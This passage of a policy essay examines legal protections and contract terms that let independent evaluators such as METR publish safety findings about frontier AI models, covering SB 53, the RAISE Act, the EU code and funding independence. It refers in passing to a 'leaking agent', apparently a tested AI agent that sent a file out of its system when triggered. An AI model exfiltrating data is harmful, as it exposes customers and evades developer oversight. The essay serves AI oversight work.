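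SB 53 requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and an overseer could use it. But the law doesn't release the overseer from its contract. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. A METR employee working inside Anthropic is not an Anthropic employee, so this protection probably doesn't apply to them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

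The EU's code goes further. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing the results, whether legally or technically, such as by cutting off their accounts. Among other conditions, evaluators must protect users' private data and follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

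This protection comes closest to a right to publish, but it has large gaps. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. An evaluator would probably struggle to enforce in court a promise that a company made to the European Commission. The protection is also less suited to evaluators who read internal documents before release than to those who test a released model. The 30 business days amount to six weeks, half the life of the leaking agent.

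European whistleblower law may also protect some outside evaluators. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it extends to contractors as well as employees. It allows public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, so an evaluator with an early sign of danger may have no breach to report.

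### Better terms

Overseers can fix some of these problems in the contract, before anyone knows the test results. A developer that wants credit for outside testing has a reason to accept fair terms at that stage, but an alarming result would give it a reason to resist them, and by then the overseer would already have done the work.

The contract should name a small set of facts that the developer can never remove. For the leaking agent, the overseer could then always publish that it tested the agent, which version it tested, that a file left the system, how many runs there were, and what customers can do about the leak. The developer could still redact the trigger, its customers' data and its training methods. This list would help early warning more than a general right to publish "conclusions", because METR had that right in November and readers still couldn't check its reasoning. The list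 might also lead some developers to offer less access, but that is often acceptable for warnings about immediate hazards, since customers can usually act on a few plain facts.

The overseer should also be able to disclose that it began an assessment and that the developer ended it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the agreed terms by withdrawing, as any company in the May pilot could have.

A fixed review period would stop a developer from blocking publication by delaying its response. The overseer would send its draft and could publish if the developer didn't respond in time. About five working days would be enough for a short factual warning, while a 100-page report might need the 30 business days in the EU code. The developer would have to identify each passage it wanted removed and give a reason. It could still respond in time and object to everything, so the contract should name a neutral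 reader with the technical knowledge to rule on the objections quickly.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish but shouldn't be left with the developer because they are urgent. An overseer that thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon should be free to tell a named government body immediately, even if its contract makes the information confidential. Without this exception, many confidentiality agreements could make the overseer ask the developer's permission first. The exception does the developer little harm, because the information doesn't reach its rivals.

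Governments can also keep secrets for too long. Semafor reported that organisations from the left and the right had asked the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public. Confidential reports to the government should therefore be subject to a set period, after which the overseer could publish a notice saying only that it had made the report, unless the notice itself would help an attacker.

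Independent funding would help with another pressure, evaluators' financial dependence on developers. Anthropic itself thinks that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR also says that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use, and that it uses them for engineering as well as evaluations. A government or a pooled fund could pay for that use at the normal price, so that no company could make an overseer's work more expensive after a critical report.

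Even an overseer with $71 million can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants it access. Only a law can remove that dependence, by requiring developers to give a qualified overseer access and forbidding them to dismiss it for what it publishes. The developer also should not choose the overseer alone, because it could comply with the law by picking the most lenient one. Until such a law exists, overseers can strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing work that doesn't meet them, so that a developer can't get a more favourable contract from another evaluator.
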